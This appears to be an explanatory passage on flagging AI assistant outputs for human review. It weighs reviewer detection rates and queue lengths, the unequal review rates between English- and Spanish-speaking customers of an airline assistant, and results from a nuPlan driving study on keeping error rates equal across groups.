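Reviewer mistakes also change how the policies compare. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful requests they see, they catch an average of 28.8 under the either-flags policy and 24 with one estimator. The extra 50 reviews are then worthwhile only if preventing one miss is worth more than 10.4 reviews. Longer queues may also make reviewers less careful. If reading 150 requests instead of 100 lowered their detection rate from 80% to below 67%, they would catch fewer harmful requests under the either-flags policy than with one estimator, despite doing 50% more reviews.

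### Unequal review across groups

A shared threshold can send some groups of customers to review far more often than others. Suppose 800 of the airline's requests are in English and 200 in Spanish, and the 100 flagged requests include 40 in English and 60 in Spanish. Spanish speakers wait for a person 30% of the time and English speakers 5% of the time. If the assistant makes more mistakes in Spanish, the extra reviews protect Spanish speakers. If it is no less accurate in Spanish but gives Spanish wording lower token probabilities, they wait longer for no benefit. An estimator that compares meanings might then treat the two groups more equally.

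Keeping error rates similar across groups can mean sending a much larger share of cases to review in some groups than in others. In the nuPlan experiment, Zhang, Luo and colleagues divided the driving scenarios into six groups. The original predictor's error rate ranged from 6.1% to 37.7% across these groups. The standard method met the 5% error target overall but exceeded it in two groups where the original predictor's error rate was relatively low. CARE kept the average error between 3.0% and 4.5% in all six groups, but it sent 10.1% of cases to review in one group and 56.5% in another.
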